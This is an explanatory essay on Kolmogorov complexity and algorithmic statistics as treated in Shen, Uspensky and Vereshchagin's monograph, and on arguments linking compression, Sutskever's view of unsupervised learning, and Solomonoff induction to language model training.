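# Shen, Uspensky and Vereshchagin's "Kolmogorov Complexity and Algorithmic Randomness" and the idea that intelligence is compression

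## What does the book cover, and which part of it does the reading list recommend?

Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information a single object contains. If the object is written as a string of zeros and ones, its complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints the string. A very short program can print a million zeros, but the shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is almost certainly not much shorter than the results themselves. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea separately in the 1960s. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Algorithmic Randomness* (2017), by Alexander Shen, Vladimir Uspensky and Nikolay Vereshchagin, is a 511-page monograph on the theory that developed from it.

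The book grew out of a seminar that Kolmogorov started at Moscow State University in the early 1980s. A Russian edition came out in Moscow in 2013. The American Mathematical Society published the English edition in 2017, as volume 220 of Mathematical Surveys and Monographs, and allowed the authors to keep a free electronic copy on their homepages. Outside mathematics, the book is known because it appears on a reading list attributed to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The list recommends a chapter on what makes one explanation of some data better than another. Sutskever also drew on Kolmogorov complexity in a 2023 talk about why machines can learn from unlabelled data.

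### Complexity, and why nobody can compute it

A decompressor is any algorithm D that takes a binary string and returns a binary string. If D turns y into x, then y is a description of x, and C_D(x) is the length in bits of the shortest such y. D may be very slow and may run forever on some inputs. The definition doesn't require a compressor, which would be a procedure for finding the short description.

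So far the measure depends entirely on D. A decompressor that prints *War and Peace* on empty input gives that novel a complexity of zero. Solomonoff and Kolmogorov rescued the definition by proving that some decompressor is at least as good as every other, up to a constant. The proof takes a few lines. Write programs in a language that lets a reader, going from left to right, see where each program ends (doubling every bit and then adding 01 is enough). Let D read a program P off the front of its input and run P on whatever remains, so that D(Py) = P(y). Now P can be any rival decompressor. If y is the shortest description of x under P, then Py is a description of x under D, and therefore

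C_D(x) ≤ C_P(x) + length of P.

Switching makes the description longer by the length of P, which does not depend on x. A self-extracting archive works the same way, with a small decompressing program in front of the data. Once we fix one optimal D, we can drop the subscript and call C(x) the Kolmogorov complexity of x.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it is meaningless to call one particular string simpler than another, because changing the optimal decompressor can reverse the comparison. They expect the constant for switching between two natural programming languages to be a few thousand bits or even a few hundred, which matters little for a long novel with a complexity of around 100,000 bits. Strictly, though, every claim in the theory is about what happens as strings grow longer.

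Most strings cannot be compressed by more than a few bits. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1 descriptions shorter than n − c bits, and each describes at most one string, so fewer than one in 2^c of the strings of length n have complexity below n − c. For example, fewer than one in a thousand strings of length 100 have complexity below 90. The authors propose a bet that if you toss a coin 80,000 times and save the result as a 10,000-byte file, no compression software that existed before the tosses will shorten the file by more than 10 bytes. For any one compressor, the chance of losing the bet is below 2^−80.

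No algorithm computes the function C. The proof is a version of Berry's paradox, which concerns "the minimal natural number that cannot be defined by at most fourteen English words". That phrase has fourteen words and defines the number. Similarly, if some algorithm did compute C, a short program could go through all strings in order, stop at the first one with complexity above N, and print it. This program would consist of a fixed piece of code plus the number N, which takes about log N bits to write down (logarithms are to base 2). The program would therefore describe, in about log N bits, a string that has no description of N bits or fewer, which is a contradiction for large N. The same reasoning rules out any computable lower bound on C that grows without limit. Every compressed file gives an upper bound, but nobody can prove that a given long string has no much better compression.

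### What is in the fourteen chapters

Chapters 1 and 2 develop C(x) and its conditional form C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x as input. Chapter 3 defines randomness for infinite sequences, following Kolmogorov's student Per Martin-Löf. Chapters 4 to 6 introduce the variants of complexity related to Solomonoff's a priori probability. Chapter 7 compares complexity with Shannon's entropy, which measures the average information in a random source rather than the information in one object. Chapter 8 gives applications, including a proof that there are infinitely many primes. Chapter 9 treats randomness as the failure of every gambling strategy. Chapters 10 to 13 are closer to research and cover, in order, inequalities between complexities, information that two strings share, transmission through networks, and links with logic. Chapter 14 is titled "Algorithmic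 statistics". One appendix covers the foundations of probability, and the other reproduces a brochure that Uspensky based on a 2005 lecture to school students and undergraduates.

Shen, Uspensky and Vereshchagin write in the preface that they do not try to be comprehensive. They chose the topics they thought most important, and they credit an older textbook, by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, with covering almost everything known when it appeared in 1993. Rojas (2019), in *Book Review*, compared the two and told readers to buy both. He thought Li and Vitányi's text had the polish of three editions, while the newer one got to the heart of the subject faster.

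### The list and its page number

John Carmack, the game developer, told the magazine Dallas Innovates in February 2023 that he had asked Sutskever for something to read on AI. Sutskever gave him "a list of like 40 research papers" and told him that anyone who really learned them would know 90% of what mattered. Turing Post, a newsletter, says this was in 2020. Days after the interview, Carmack said he had expected Sutskever to make the list public, but Sutskever did not.

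In 2024 a list of 27 items began to circulate. According to a web page signed jackdoe, one of the places that preserve it, the list came from a post on X and a shared browser folder, and nobody has confirmed that it is the real one. The real one is also supposed to have about 40 items. Most of the 27 are papers on neural networks. One entry consists only of "PAGE 434 onwards" and a subject, with Kolmogorov's name misspelt.

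The reading list recommends starting at page 434, which is in chapter 14, "Algorithmic statistics", in both the printed edition and the authors' own typeset file. The page numbers differ between the two, however. In print, page 434 falls at the end of a long proof in section 14.3, which is an odd place to start. In the typeset file, it is the second page of the chapter, where the authors set out the basic definitions, so whoever wrote the entry was probably looking at that file. A book on the list from the publisher Manning puts the entry under the same heading, in a chapter called *Simplicity Hidden in Complexity*.

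### What counts as a good explanation

Ordinary statistics works well when an experiment can be repeated, or when the statistician already has a family of candidate distributions. Chapter 14 starts from a case with neither. Someone switches on a black box once, it emits a million bits, and the problem is to determine what can be inferred from them about the inside of the box.

If the bits are all zeros, most people would guess that the box can only produce zeros. If the bits show no pattern, they would guess that it contains a random bit generator. The book's intermediate example has 500,000 zeros followed by 500,000 bits without visible regularity, and the natural guess is that the box prints zeros and then switches to a random mode. Each guess amounts to naming a finite set A of strings that the box might have produced. For the intermediate example, A contains every million-bit string that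 begins with 500,000 zeros, so it has 2^500,000 members.

Such a set is a good explanation of x if it meets two conditions. A must be simple, meaning that C(A), the complexity of the full list of its members, is small. And x must be a typical member of A. To make "typical" exact, notice that anyone who knows A can point to x by its position in the list, which takes log|A| bits, where |A| is the number of members. For most members no shorter way exists. The randomness deficiency of x in A is the number of bits by which x falls short of this:

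d(x|A) = log|A| − C(x|A).

At most a fraction 2^−k of the members of A have a deficiency above k, so a large deficiency means that x has some regularity not explained by its membership in A.

Three models of the half-zeros string compare as follows if its second half is incompressible. The figures are in bits and ignore small terms.

| Model | Complexity of the model | Log of the set's size | Sum | Randomness deficiency |
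|---|---|---|---|---|
| All million-bit strings | about 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| All that begin with 500,000 zeros | about 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 | about 0 |
| The string alone | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 | about 0 |

As a model of the string, the set of all million-bit strings doesn't capture the zeros. The set that contains only the string itself captures everything, but its description includes half a million bits of noise.

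The column of sums is there because a model also yields a way to encode x: describe A, then give the position of x in A. This is a two-part description, and since no description can beat the shortest one,

C(x) ≤ C(A) + log|A|,

up to a logarithmic term. Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023), in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, work through the case of a biased coin that lands on one side twice as often as on the other. Record n tosses. The model is the set of all n-bit strings with the same number of ones, and naming it costs only about log n bits. The position within the set costs about 0.918n bits, which is Shannon's entropy for such a coin, and with high probability no description of the record is much shorter. A model of this kind can be excellent even though it predicts no single toss.

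The shortest total length is not enough to choose a model, because the last two rows of the table both sum to 500,000. Semenov and colleagues call the one-string model "too specific" and compare the problem to overfitting, where a model has more parameters than there are data points. They choose the model with the smallest complexity among those that reach the shortest total. All the structure is then in the model, and the noise is in the position.

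### The trade-off curve, and strings without an explanation

Kolmogorov proposed in 1974 to look at all the models of a string x together. For each k, the resulting curve shows the logarithm of the size of the smallest set that contains x and has complexity at most k bits. If x has length n, the curve starts at height n, because when k is near zero the only set sure to contain x is the set of all strings of length n. The curve reaches zero by k = C(x), the complexity of x, when k is large enough to allow the set containing only x.

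In between, every extra bit of budget lowers the curve by at least one bit, because we can cut A into 2^i equal pieces and keep the piece that holds x. Naming that piece takes i more bits, and the new set is 2^i times smaller. The curve for the half-zeros string drops immediately from 1,000,000 to 500,000 and then declines at this minimum rate. The reverse move, from a small complex set to a large simple one of equal total length, is not always possible, which is another reason to prefer the larger set.

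Shen and colleagues prove that essentially every curve that obeys these rules belongs to some string, provided the curve itself is simple to describe. Two strings of equal complexity can therefore differ considerably in how they can be explained. On page 434 of the printed edition, they note that C(x) does not completely describe the properties of x.

The worst curve falls at the minimum rate until the budget nears C(x) and then drops straight down. A string with this curve has no good simple explanation, and the book calls such strings non-stochastic. A numerical example shows why they exist. There are about 2^300,000 sets that have complexity at most 300,000 bits and at most 2^650,000 members. Together they cover at most about 2^950,000 strings, far fewer than the 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits. Let t be the first million-bit string they leave uncovered. The list of these sets is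 enough to find t and has complexity of about 300,000, so C(t) is about 300,000 too. Any model with complexity of at most 300,000 that contains t must have more than 2^650,000 members, because t is in none of the smaller ones. The deficiency of t in such a model is at least 650,000 − 300,000 = 350,000 bits, so no model much simpler than the set containing only t explains t.

In their survey *Algorithmic statistics*, Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) ask how often strings with no good simple model turn up in real life. The theorems in the book suggest that they hardly ever do. If a sequence is random with respect to some computable probability distribution, its initial segments always have good models of only logarithmic complexity. Under mild conditions on α, the chance that a randomly chosen program prints a string with no good model of α bits or fewer is roughly 2^−α.

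Running time supports the same conclusion. To print t from its short description, a computer has to wait for every halting program of up to about 300,000 bits to finish, and the slowest of these takes longer than any physical process could. According to Semenov and colleagues, running time and simple models are linked in this way for every string. Up to logarithmic terms, a string's trade-off curve matches a curve that shows how its shortest program shrinks as the permitted running time grows to such astronomical lengths. A string that some short program prints in reasonable time therefore always has a good simple model.

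### The discouraging result and the authors' warning

A stranger difficulty concerns the good models. Let l be at least C(x), and suppose a simple algorithm lists all N strings of complexity at most l, in whatever order it finds them. Writing N in binary gives a sum of powers of two, and the list can be cut into consecutive blocks of those sizes. The block containing x, treated as a model of x, lies on the trade-off curve, so no model does better on both size and complexity. For any model A of x, some block of this kind is at least as good in both complexity and total description length, and can be computed from A with almost no extra information.

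If the block has 2^s members, specifying it requires the first l − s binary digits of N. These carry the same information as the first l − s digits of Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. Ω does not depend on x. The string x affects only how many digits of Ω the model contains, and more complex models contain more digits. A model can therefore be optimal by the chapter's two criteria and hold no information specific to the data, which the book calls "discouraging".

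The damage is limited for data like the half-zeros string, where the best model has almost no complexity and so can encode almost no digits of Ω. The problem grows when a good model has to be complex. Shen and colleagues also point out that the result covers only this special family of blocks. For a random string, the set of all strings with the same first half and the set of all strings with the same second half are both good models, but they contain entirely different information. They mention a possible fix, which is to also require that a short program that halts on every input can compute the model A from x. In all their examples, the intuitively right models pass this test, while the blocks can fail it.

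Section 14.7, "A bit of philosophy", applies the framework to science as a whole. It treats the record of every observation humanity has ever made as the data, and scientific theories as the models. A good theory is then one that is simple and also concrete, meaning that it allows only a small set of worlds. Alternatively, it is one relative to which the data have little randomness deficiency, because it has captured all their regularities. The section also gives the everyday example of a photograph of a sand dune. The exact position of each grain makes the picture very complex. A compressor could keep only the model (the dune's shape, its place, the type of sand) and have the decompressor place new grains at random, and a viewer would hardly notice.

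Shen, Uspensky and Vereshchagin caution that this is "just an analogy" and that readers should not expect theorems about two-part descriptions to apply directly in practice. The theory ignores compressors and how long a decompressor runs, so it doesn't explain how to find a good model or how much computation the search would take. They suspect that these omissions may also cause the paradox about Ω.

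## Why would a better compressor be a better learner?

One link between learning and compression is exact and applies directly in practice. It does not require Kolmogorov complexity, and it concerns the loss that engineers try to reduce when they train a language model.

### From predictions to a short file

A language model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its log loss on each token in the text is −log2 of the probability it gave that token. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, or 6 bits in total. Multiplying the probabilities gives 1/64 for the whole text, and −log2(1/64) is also 6.

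Arithmetic coding compresses the text into a file whose length in bits is almost equal to this loss. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens in alphabetical order, giving each a share as wide as its probability. It then divides the first token's share among the possible second tokens in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. The three-token text ends up with a segment 1/64 wide. The encoder sends the binary digits of the segment's midpoint and stops when they identify the segment, which takes 7 digits here. The decoder runs the same model. It checks which share the point falls in, writes down that token, feeds it to the model and repeats this for the next token. The code for a text x has ⌈−log2 P(x)⌉ + 1 bits, where P(x) is the probability the model gives to the whole text, so it is never more than 2 bits longer than the total log loss, however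 long the text is.

The average log loss can't fall below the entropy of the source, and Shannon proved that no code can use fewer bits than this on average. The excess over the entropy measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Training can reduce only this excess, and every bit it removes from the total loss makes the compressed file one bit shorter. On a text of a billion tokens, a drop of 0.1 bits per token makes the file 12.5 megabytes shorter. Anyone who trains a model on log loss is therefore training a compressor, even if they never use it to compress a file.

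### From a compressor back to predictions

Getting a good predictor from a good compressor is harder than the reverse. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) starts from the experimental finding that compressors built from language models rival the best available, while predictors built from ordinary compressors are poor.

One way to build such a predictor is to compress the text so far, then compress it again with each candidate token added, and favour the candidates that lengthen the file least. A candidate that adds k bits gets weight 2^−k. Delétang and colleagues used this construction in 2024 and acknowledged that it can introduce an error at every token. File lengths are whole numbers of bits, so the ratio between two weights is always a power of two. Mazor and colleagues give the example of a source that emits 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability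 0.4. The closest probabilities these weights can give are 2/3 and 1/3, and coding with them takes an extra 0.014 bits per symbol, or 14,000 bits over a million symbols.

A better method would predict the next token from the probabilities of complete texts. A compressor that encodes a text in L bits in effect assigns it a probability of 2^−L. For each candidate token, one could add up the probabilities of all the texts that continue with it. But the number of continuations grows exponentially with length, so adding them one by one is infeasible.

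Monotone compressors allow a shortcut. They preserve dictionary order, so if x comes before y, the code of x comes before the code of y. Texts with the same beginning are next to each other in dictionary order, so their codes are too. Mazor and colleagues imagine feeding random bits to the decoder. The bit strings that decode to texts with a given beginning form one unbroken block, and a binary search finds its two ends. The size of the block gives the probability of that beginning. Dividing the probability of the beginning followed by a particular token by the probability of the beginning alone gives the predicted probability that this token comes next.

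A predictor is δ-optimal if its average loss for a whole text is at most δ bits above the entropy, and a compressor is δ-optimal if its average code length meets the same bound. Either is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the text. Mazor and colleagues prove that every efficient δ-optimal predictor yields an efficient (δ + 2)-optimal monotone compressor, because arithmetic coding is monotone. In the other direction, every efficient δ-optimal monotone compressor yields an efficient δ-optimal predictor.

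They also prove that the equivalence fails for compressors in general if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography assumes they exist. For example, a text can be easy to compress but hard to predict if it consists of a long string of pseudorandom bits followed by the short seed that generated them. A compressor can store only the seed, but a predictor that reads from left to right reaches the pseudorandom bits first, and no efficient predictor can do noticeably better on them than guessing.

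Mazor and colleagues suggest that the predictors in earlier experiments were poor because of the missing order, but this is probably only part of the explanation. Their method guarantees only that a predictor is as good as the compressor it came from, and an ordinary file compressor is far from optimal on English.

### Sutskever's argument

In August 2023 Sutskever gave a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley called "An Observation on Generalization", in which he tried to explain why training on raw, unlabelled data makes a system better at tasks people care about. Supervised learning already had an explanation. If a learner picks one of N functions and does well on m labelled examples, it will very probably do nearly as well on new examples from the same source, provided m is much larger than log N. No such guarantee covers a model that is trained to predict the next word when its users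 want translations. If the raw data are pure noise, training on them cannot help.

To answer this, Sutskever considers compressing a large body of raw data, X, together with the data for a task, Y. A good enough compressor will use patterns in X to shorten Y. The result should be no longer than the total length of the two files compressed separately, and the saving measures the structure they share. If X is English text, Y is French text, and a simple rule turns one into the other, a good compressor would find the rule.

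A weak compressor can miss what two files share. The common file compressor gzip, for example, looks back only 32 kilobytes, so it misses any repetition over a longer distance. The saving from compressing two files together can also overstate what they share. Suppose X and Y are both the first million binary digits of π. A compressor with a long memory doesn't shorten the first copy, but it encodes the second as a repeat of the first and saves about a million bits. But a short program can print those digits, so the two files share only as much information as that program contains.

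Sutskever then asked how much a learner might be missing. Kim (2024), in *An Observation on Generalization*, a set of slides about the talk, raises the possibility that current unsupervised methods are very bad. The shortfall is called regret, the number of extra bits a method needs for Y compared with the best method that also has X. Suppose Y is a list of verdicts, good or bad, on 1,000 film reviews, and anyone may read the reviews. Guessing takes 1,000 bits. A method that has learned English from X might need 300, and if the best possible method needs 250, the regret is 50 bits. If X is random noise instead, guessing may be the best that any method can do, and guessing then has zero regret. As Sutskever himself pointed out, low regret means that a learner has got what there was to get from X, which may be nothing.

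The method with the lowest regret, on his account, is the shortest program that prints Y when given X, whose length is C(Y|X). The proof that an optimal decompressor exists, known as the invariance theorem, also covers this case. For any computable compressor Z,

C(Y|X) ≤ Z(Y|X) + length of the program for Z + a constant,

where Z(Y|X) is the number of bits Z needs for Y when it has X. X here is an entire dataset, not a single example.

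According to *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, a blog post on the talk, this formula describes what engineers do when they train a network on unlabelled images and then fit a small classifier on top. The corresponding program contains the training code, the weights of the small classifier, and corrections for the labels the classifier gets wrong. The large network adds almost nothing to the program's length, because the program can rebuild the network from X.

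The inequality is a theorem, but it guarantees little for small tasks. A training program of 100 kilobytes is 800,000 bits long. For the film reviews, the theorem guarantees only that no rival with a program of that size can beat the ideal by more than about 800,000 bits, yet anyone can write down the list in 1,000 bits. The bound is useful only when Y is long or the rival programs are very short. Experiments can show that one method beats another, but not that its regret against the ideal is low, because no general method gives useful lower bounds on C(Y|X).

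### Compressing everything together

A practical problem remained. Engineers can train a network on a huge dataset, but in 2023 they had no good way to supply the whole of it as an input. Sutskever therefore replaced the conditional program with a joint one, using the chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity:

C(X,Y) = C(X) + C(Y|X), up to a logarithmic term.

The easy half of the proof joins a program for X to a program that computes Y from X. Together they print both strings, with a logarithmic number of extra bits to mark where the first program ends. Sutskever skipped the other half, which is a counting argument. Let m be C(X,Y). Fewer than 2^(m+1) pairs have complexity at most m. Suppose about 2^k of them have X as their first member. Given X, a program can list those pairs and pick out the right one with about k bits, so C(Y|X) is at most about k. At most about 2^(m−k) strings can be the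 first member of that many pairs, so about m − k bits are enough to pick out X among them, and C(X) is at most about m − k. The sum C(X) + C(Y|X) is therefore at most about m.

The shortest program for both files therefore uses no more bits for Y, up to the logarithmic term, than the ideal conditional program would. Engineers already compress datasets jointly. The total log loss over a combined dataset is the length of the compressed joint file, excluding the bits needed to describe the model, and adding another dataset adds more terms to the sum. A December 2025 note by the blogger calls the route through C(Y|X) an unnecessary detour, since the shortest program for everything observed is the natural goal from the start.

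The chain rule is exact enough for the ideal compressor, but it doesn't carry over to compressors that are merely close to ideal. They can compress the data as a whole very well and still learn nothing about a small task. Suppose X compresses to 250 gigabytes at best, and a real compressor comes within one part in a million of the best joint length. It may still waste 250 kilobytes, or 2 million bits, which is 2,000 times the number of bits needed to encode every verdict in the film reviews by guessing.

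### Gradient descent as a search for programs

The argument so far concerns an ideal compressor that nobody can run. Sutskever connected it to real systems by comparing the training of a neural network to a search over programs. A network is a circuit, which is a small computer with limited memory and a limited number of steps. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights little by little to reduce the loss, and in effect searches for a program that fits the data. Larger networks can imitate more programs, so he suggested that they come closer to the ideal compressor and have less regret.

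He used the same idea to explain why new network designs seldom help much: an old design can usually imitate a new one. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was an exception. The recurrent networks that preceded it could not easily imitate it because they had to fit all their earlier input into a small internal state.

No theorem supports this part of the argument. Even if a network could represent a short program, gradient descent might not find it. According to *Ilya Sutskever*, a page of notes on his talk, Sutskever told the audience that the search procedure is the biggest gap in the comparison. The ideal compressor tries every program from scratch, while gradient descent moves in small steps from its current position. The order of the data therefore matters, and features that a network learns early tend to persist. Sutskever also conceded that the analogy does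 not apply everywhere.

The blog post defends its argument by saying that networks trained by gradient descent generalise well, which suggests that they are fairly simple programs. This inference assumes that simple programs are the ones that generalise, which is much of what the argument was supposed to explain.

Sutskever did offer an experiment. He admitted that the behaviour of GPT models has a simpler explanation, because a system that has learned which text tends to follow which will continue a pattern. He therefore turned to Image GPT, an OpenAI project from 2020. The researchers turned each picture into a sequence of pixels and trained a transformer to predict the next pixel, without labels. To test what it had learned, they fitted a linear classifier to the activity of one internal layer. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, models that predicted pixels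 better also gave the classifier higher accuracy. The best reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 99%. On ImageNet, a larger and harder collection, the method came close to the best unsupervised methods of the time but did not match them.

The result fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. Larger models were better at both tasks, and size could have improved each one separately. Sutskever also said that compression does not explain why a linear classifier should be enough to read off the categories. The theory predicts that the model will contain useful information, but not that the information will be in a convenient form.

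### Do the weights count?

An obvious objection is that a language model is itself an enormous file. Arithmetic coding works only if the receiver has the same model, so the compressed size should include the model's weights, as in a two-part description. Sutskever mentioned this added size in passing.

Suppose a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights is trained on 10^12 tokens and reaches a loss of 2.0 bits per token. The encoded text takes up 250 gigabytes and the weights another 140, or 390 in total. The raw text, at about four bytes per token, would fill 4,000 gigabytes, so this is still strong compression. With only a billion tokens, however, the raw text would fill 4 gigabytes, and the weights alone would be 35 times larger.

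The 140 gigabytes are only an upper limit on the information in the weights. *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* gives the extreme example of a hundred-layer network whose weights are all zero, which can be replaced by a program of a few bits.

A stronger reply is to send no weights. In prequential coding, the sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of text with the untrained network, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train their networks on that batch in exactly the same way, so the networks stay identical, and the sender encodes the next batch with the improved network. The length of the file is the sum of the losses on each batch before the network trains on it. Apart from the encoded text, the receiver needs only the training program, including its settings and the random numbers that fix the starting weights.

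The network starts untrained, so the early batches take more bits to encode, and the average loss over the run is higher than the final loss. If the average is 2.1 bits per token instead of 2.0, the file comes to about 263 gigabytes. Learning then adds about 13 gigabytes, compared with the 140 that the weights add in the two-part description.

Few people would want to store files this way, because the receiver has to repeat the whole training run exactly, including rounding errors, to read the text. But the method still answers the objection when it is used only to measure code length. It also changes what counts as good compression, because two networks with the same final loss can have very different prequential lengths, and the one that learned from fewer examples has the shorter code.

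### What Sutskever said in 2025

Sutskever later found models weakest at learning from fewer examples. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said the most fundamental problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and does not make the mistakes that models make.

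Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel expected the second to have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said models resemble the first student, but even more so. He also suspected that companies choose their later training tasks with public tests in mind. Together with weak generalisation, this could explain why the models of 2025 scored so well on tests but, when asked to fix a bug, put back one they had just removed.

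Evolution might explain some of the human advantage. Sutskever accepted this explanation for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for millions of years, but thought it unlikely for mathematics and programming, which are too recent. People also learn these newer skills quickly and reliably, so he concluded that they may "have just better machine learning, period".

All of this is consistent with the theorems he used in 2023, which concern an ideal compressor, but it is evidence against large networks trained by gradient descent already being close to that ideal. If people can learn the same skills from far less data, and evolution does not explain the difference, then a much better way of learning exists and present methods have large regret.

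Sutskever also doubted that scale would close the gap. He said that training data are finite, and he did not believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He expected it to take 5 to 20 years to develop a system that learns as well as a person. He said he had opinions about the machine learning principle behind human generalisation, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them in detail.

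## Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Sutskever's ideal learner looks for the single shortest program. Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which is decades older, keeps every program that fits the data and gives shorter ones more weight. Some researchers now argue that training a large language model approximates Solomonoff's method. Others think the comparison is wrong, or too loose to explain anything.

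### Predicting an unknown source

Solomonoff wanted to assign probabilities to the outcomes of an experiment when we know nothing about its internal structure. Shen and colleagues formalise this in chapter 4 with machines that toss coins. One such machine tosses a coin until the first 1 appears and prints the number of zeros before it, so it prints i with probability 2^−(i+1). A universal machine uses coin tosses to pick a coin-tossing machine at random, then imitates it. If it picks a particular machine with probability 1/1,000, it prints each output at least 1/1,000 as often as that machine does. The probability that the universal machine prints x is called the a priori probability of x, or m(x). For every coin-tossing machine, there is a constant c such that the machine prints each output x with probability at most c·m(x).

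The coin tosses act as a random program. They spell out any particular program of n bits with probability 2^−n, so the shortest program for x contributes 2^−K(x) by itself. Here K(x) is prefix complexity, a version of Kolmogorov complexity in which no valid program is the beginning of another. It differs from C(x) by at most a logarithmic term. Longer programs for x also contribute, but the main theorem of chapter 4 shows that they raise the total by no more than a constant factor:

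m(x) = 2^−K(x), up to a constant factor.

Chapter 5 adapts the idea to prediction, using machines that print one bit at a time and may never stop. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x, so the predicted probability of a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x). After n zeros in a row, the predicted probability of a 1 is 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor. A long run of zeros will therefore probably continue, but a 1 is more likely when n is a simple number, such as 2^20, than when n is a typical number of similar size.

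### The convergence bound

Suppose a computable source μ generates the data. Let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that turns coin tosses into sequences with μ's probabilities. The universal machine's random bits begin with this program with probability 2^−K(μ), and from then on the machine behaves exactly like μ. Up to a constant factor, therefore,

M(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) μ(x).

Taking −log2 of both sides turns the probabilities into total log loss:

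−log M(x) ≤ −log μ(x) + K(μ), up to a constant.

Young (2026) derives the bound in the same way in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*. On every sequence, however long, someone who knew μ from the start could save at most about K(μ) bits compared with M.

The bound also limits the errors in the individual probabilities. The expected excess loss is the sum of one Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence per prediction, where the divergence is the average number of bits lost by using M's probabilities instead of μ's. For binary data, the squared error in the probability of a 1 is at most (ln 2)/2 times this divergence, so the expected squared errors add up to at most about (ln 2 / 2)K(μ). If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the sum is at most about 347 over an infinite sequence. On average, then, M's probability can be wrong by more than 0.1 on at most about 34,700 predictions, and the errors must eventually approach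 zero.

Predicting data well doesn't amount to explaining them. In chapter 14, a good explanation is a simple set of which the data are a typical member. Suppose we used the universal semimeasure m instead of a set. A short program can approximate m from below, so m has a short description. It also gives every string x a code length of −log m(x), which is K(x) up to a constant, so no string has any regularity left over. By these standards, m would be a perfect explanation of both a million zeros and the results of a million coin tosses. The chapter's definition excludes m because it requires a model to be a finite set with a complete list of members.

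### No computer can run it

Sterkenburg's philosophical survey *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) uses an argument of Hilary Putnam's to show that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by calculating the predictor's probabilities for the next bit at each step and choosing a bit to which it gave a probability of at most 1/2. This sequence is computable, but the predictor has a log loss of at least one bit on every symbol.

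A language model is a computable predictor, so a sequence like this exists for each one. The program that generates the sequence has to contain the model, so for a model with 140 gigabytes of weights, the program is about 1.1 trillion bits long. M would lose at most about that many bits in total before its predictions became reliable.

M escapes Putnam's argument only because it is not computable. A program can approximate M(x) with estimates that never fall, but a prediction is the ratio of two such values, so its estimates can rise or fall. They converge, but no general procedure can determine how close they are to the limit. Producing an actual prediction means stopping at some point, and Sterkenburg shows that with any computable stopping rule, the predictor is no longer guaranteed to learn every computable source.

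### A mixture learned from data

The argument that language models approximate Solomonoff induction begins with their training data, which come from many sources. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, idealise this by assuming that each training sequence comes from a source ν, drawn at random with probability w_ν. The predictor with the lowest expected log loss is then the Bayesian mixture of the sources, with the weights w_ν as its prior.

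For example, suppose half of the training sequences come from a fair coin and half from a coin that always lands heads. After three heads, the probability that the second coin produced them is 8/9, and the probability of another head is 17/18. A trained network can make this prediction without changing its weights, because the evidence about the source is in the text it has just read. This may explain in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt.

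The convergence argument works for any such mixture, with log(1/w_μ) in place of K(μ). If the mixture consists of all the computable sources, each with a weight proportional to 2^−K(ν), it is Solomonoff's predictor. Li and Teng report that in 2024 Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to approximate this predictor by training neural networks on the outputs of programs for universal Turing machines, with limits on the programs' length and running time. Relaxing these limits, with larger networks and more data, should bring the networks closer to universal prediction if training succeeds. Li and Teng call the networks' performance strong. The result supports the claim that networks can learn this kind of prediction from suitable data, but ordinary language models train on human-written text.

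Young argues that the comparison is mismatched because Solomonoff induction predicts one sequence, whereas a language model learns from many separate documents. Joining the documents end to end would add information that none of them contains, such as alphabetical order. Young instead proposes a weighted mixture of Solomonoff predictors based on different universal machines. Each new document shifts the weights towards the predictors that gave it a higher probability. The total excess loss over a dataset is at most the complexity of the process that generated the dataset, so the average excess per document falls to zero as the dataset grows. The mixture is an ideal target for training, but Young's theorems do not show that gradient descent gets near it.

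### What happens when the approximation is imperfect

Real training never reaches the ideal mixture exactly. Li and Teng measure the gap by η, the expected number of extra bits the trained predictor loses over a whole sequence from the mixture. They prove that, averaged over the sources with their training weights, the gap adds at most (ln 2)η to the total squared error. (They count the errors on every possible symbol, so for binary data their totals are twice as large as those above.)

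For a single rare source, the guarantee is much weaker. The total squared error can be as large as a constant times log(1/w_μ) + η/w_μ. For a source with a weight of 2^−20, about one in a million, and a gap of only 0.01 bits, the total squared error is at most about 14 for the ideal mixture and at most about 11,500 for the trained predictor.

Li and Teng show that errors of this size can occur. Suppose the rare source always begins with a particular string, and the mixture gives that string a probability of 2^−20. Replacing the next 10,000 or so predictions after the string with coin flips raises the expected loss over the training distribution by no more than 0.01 bits. Anyone who looked only at the average loss would hardly notice the change, but on the rare source the predictor would guess at random about 10,000 times.

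The suggested remedy is to give important but rare tasks a larger share of the training data. If a family of tasks is raised to 1% of the data and the gap is still 0.01 bits, the term η/w falls to 1, however rare the family was originally. The same calculation supports mixing some of the original data into later fine-tuning so that the model keeps its earlier skills.

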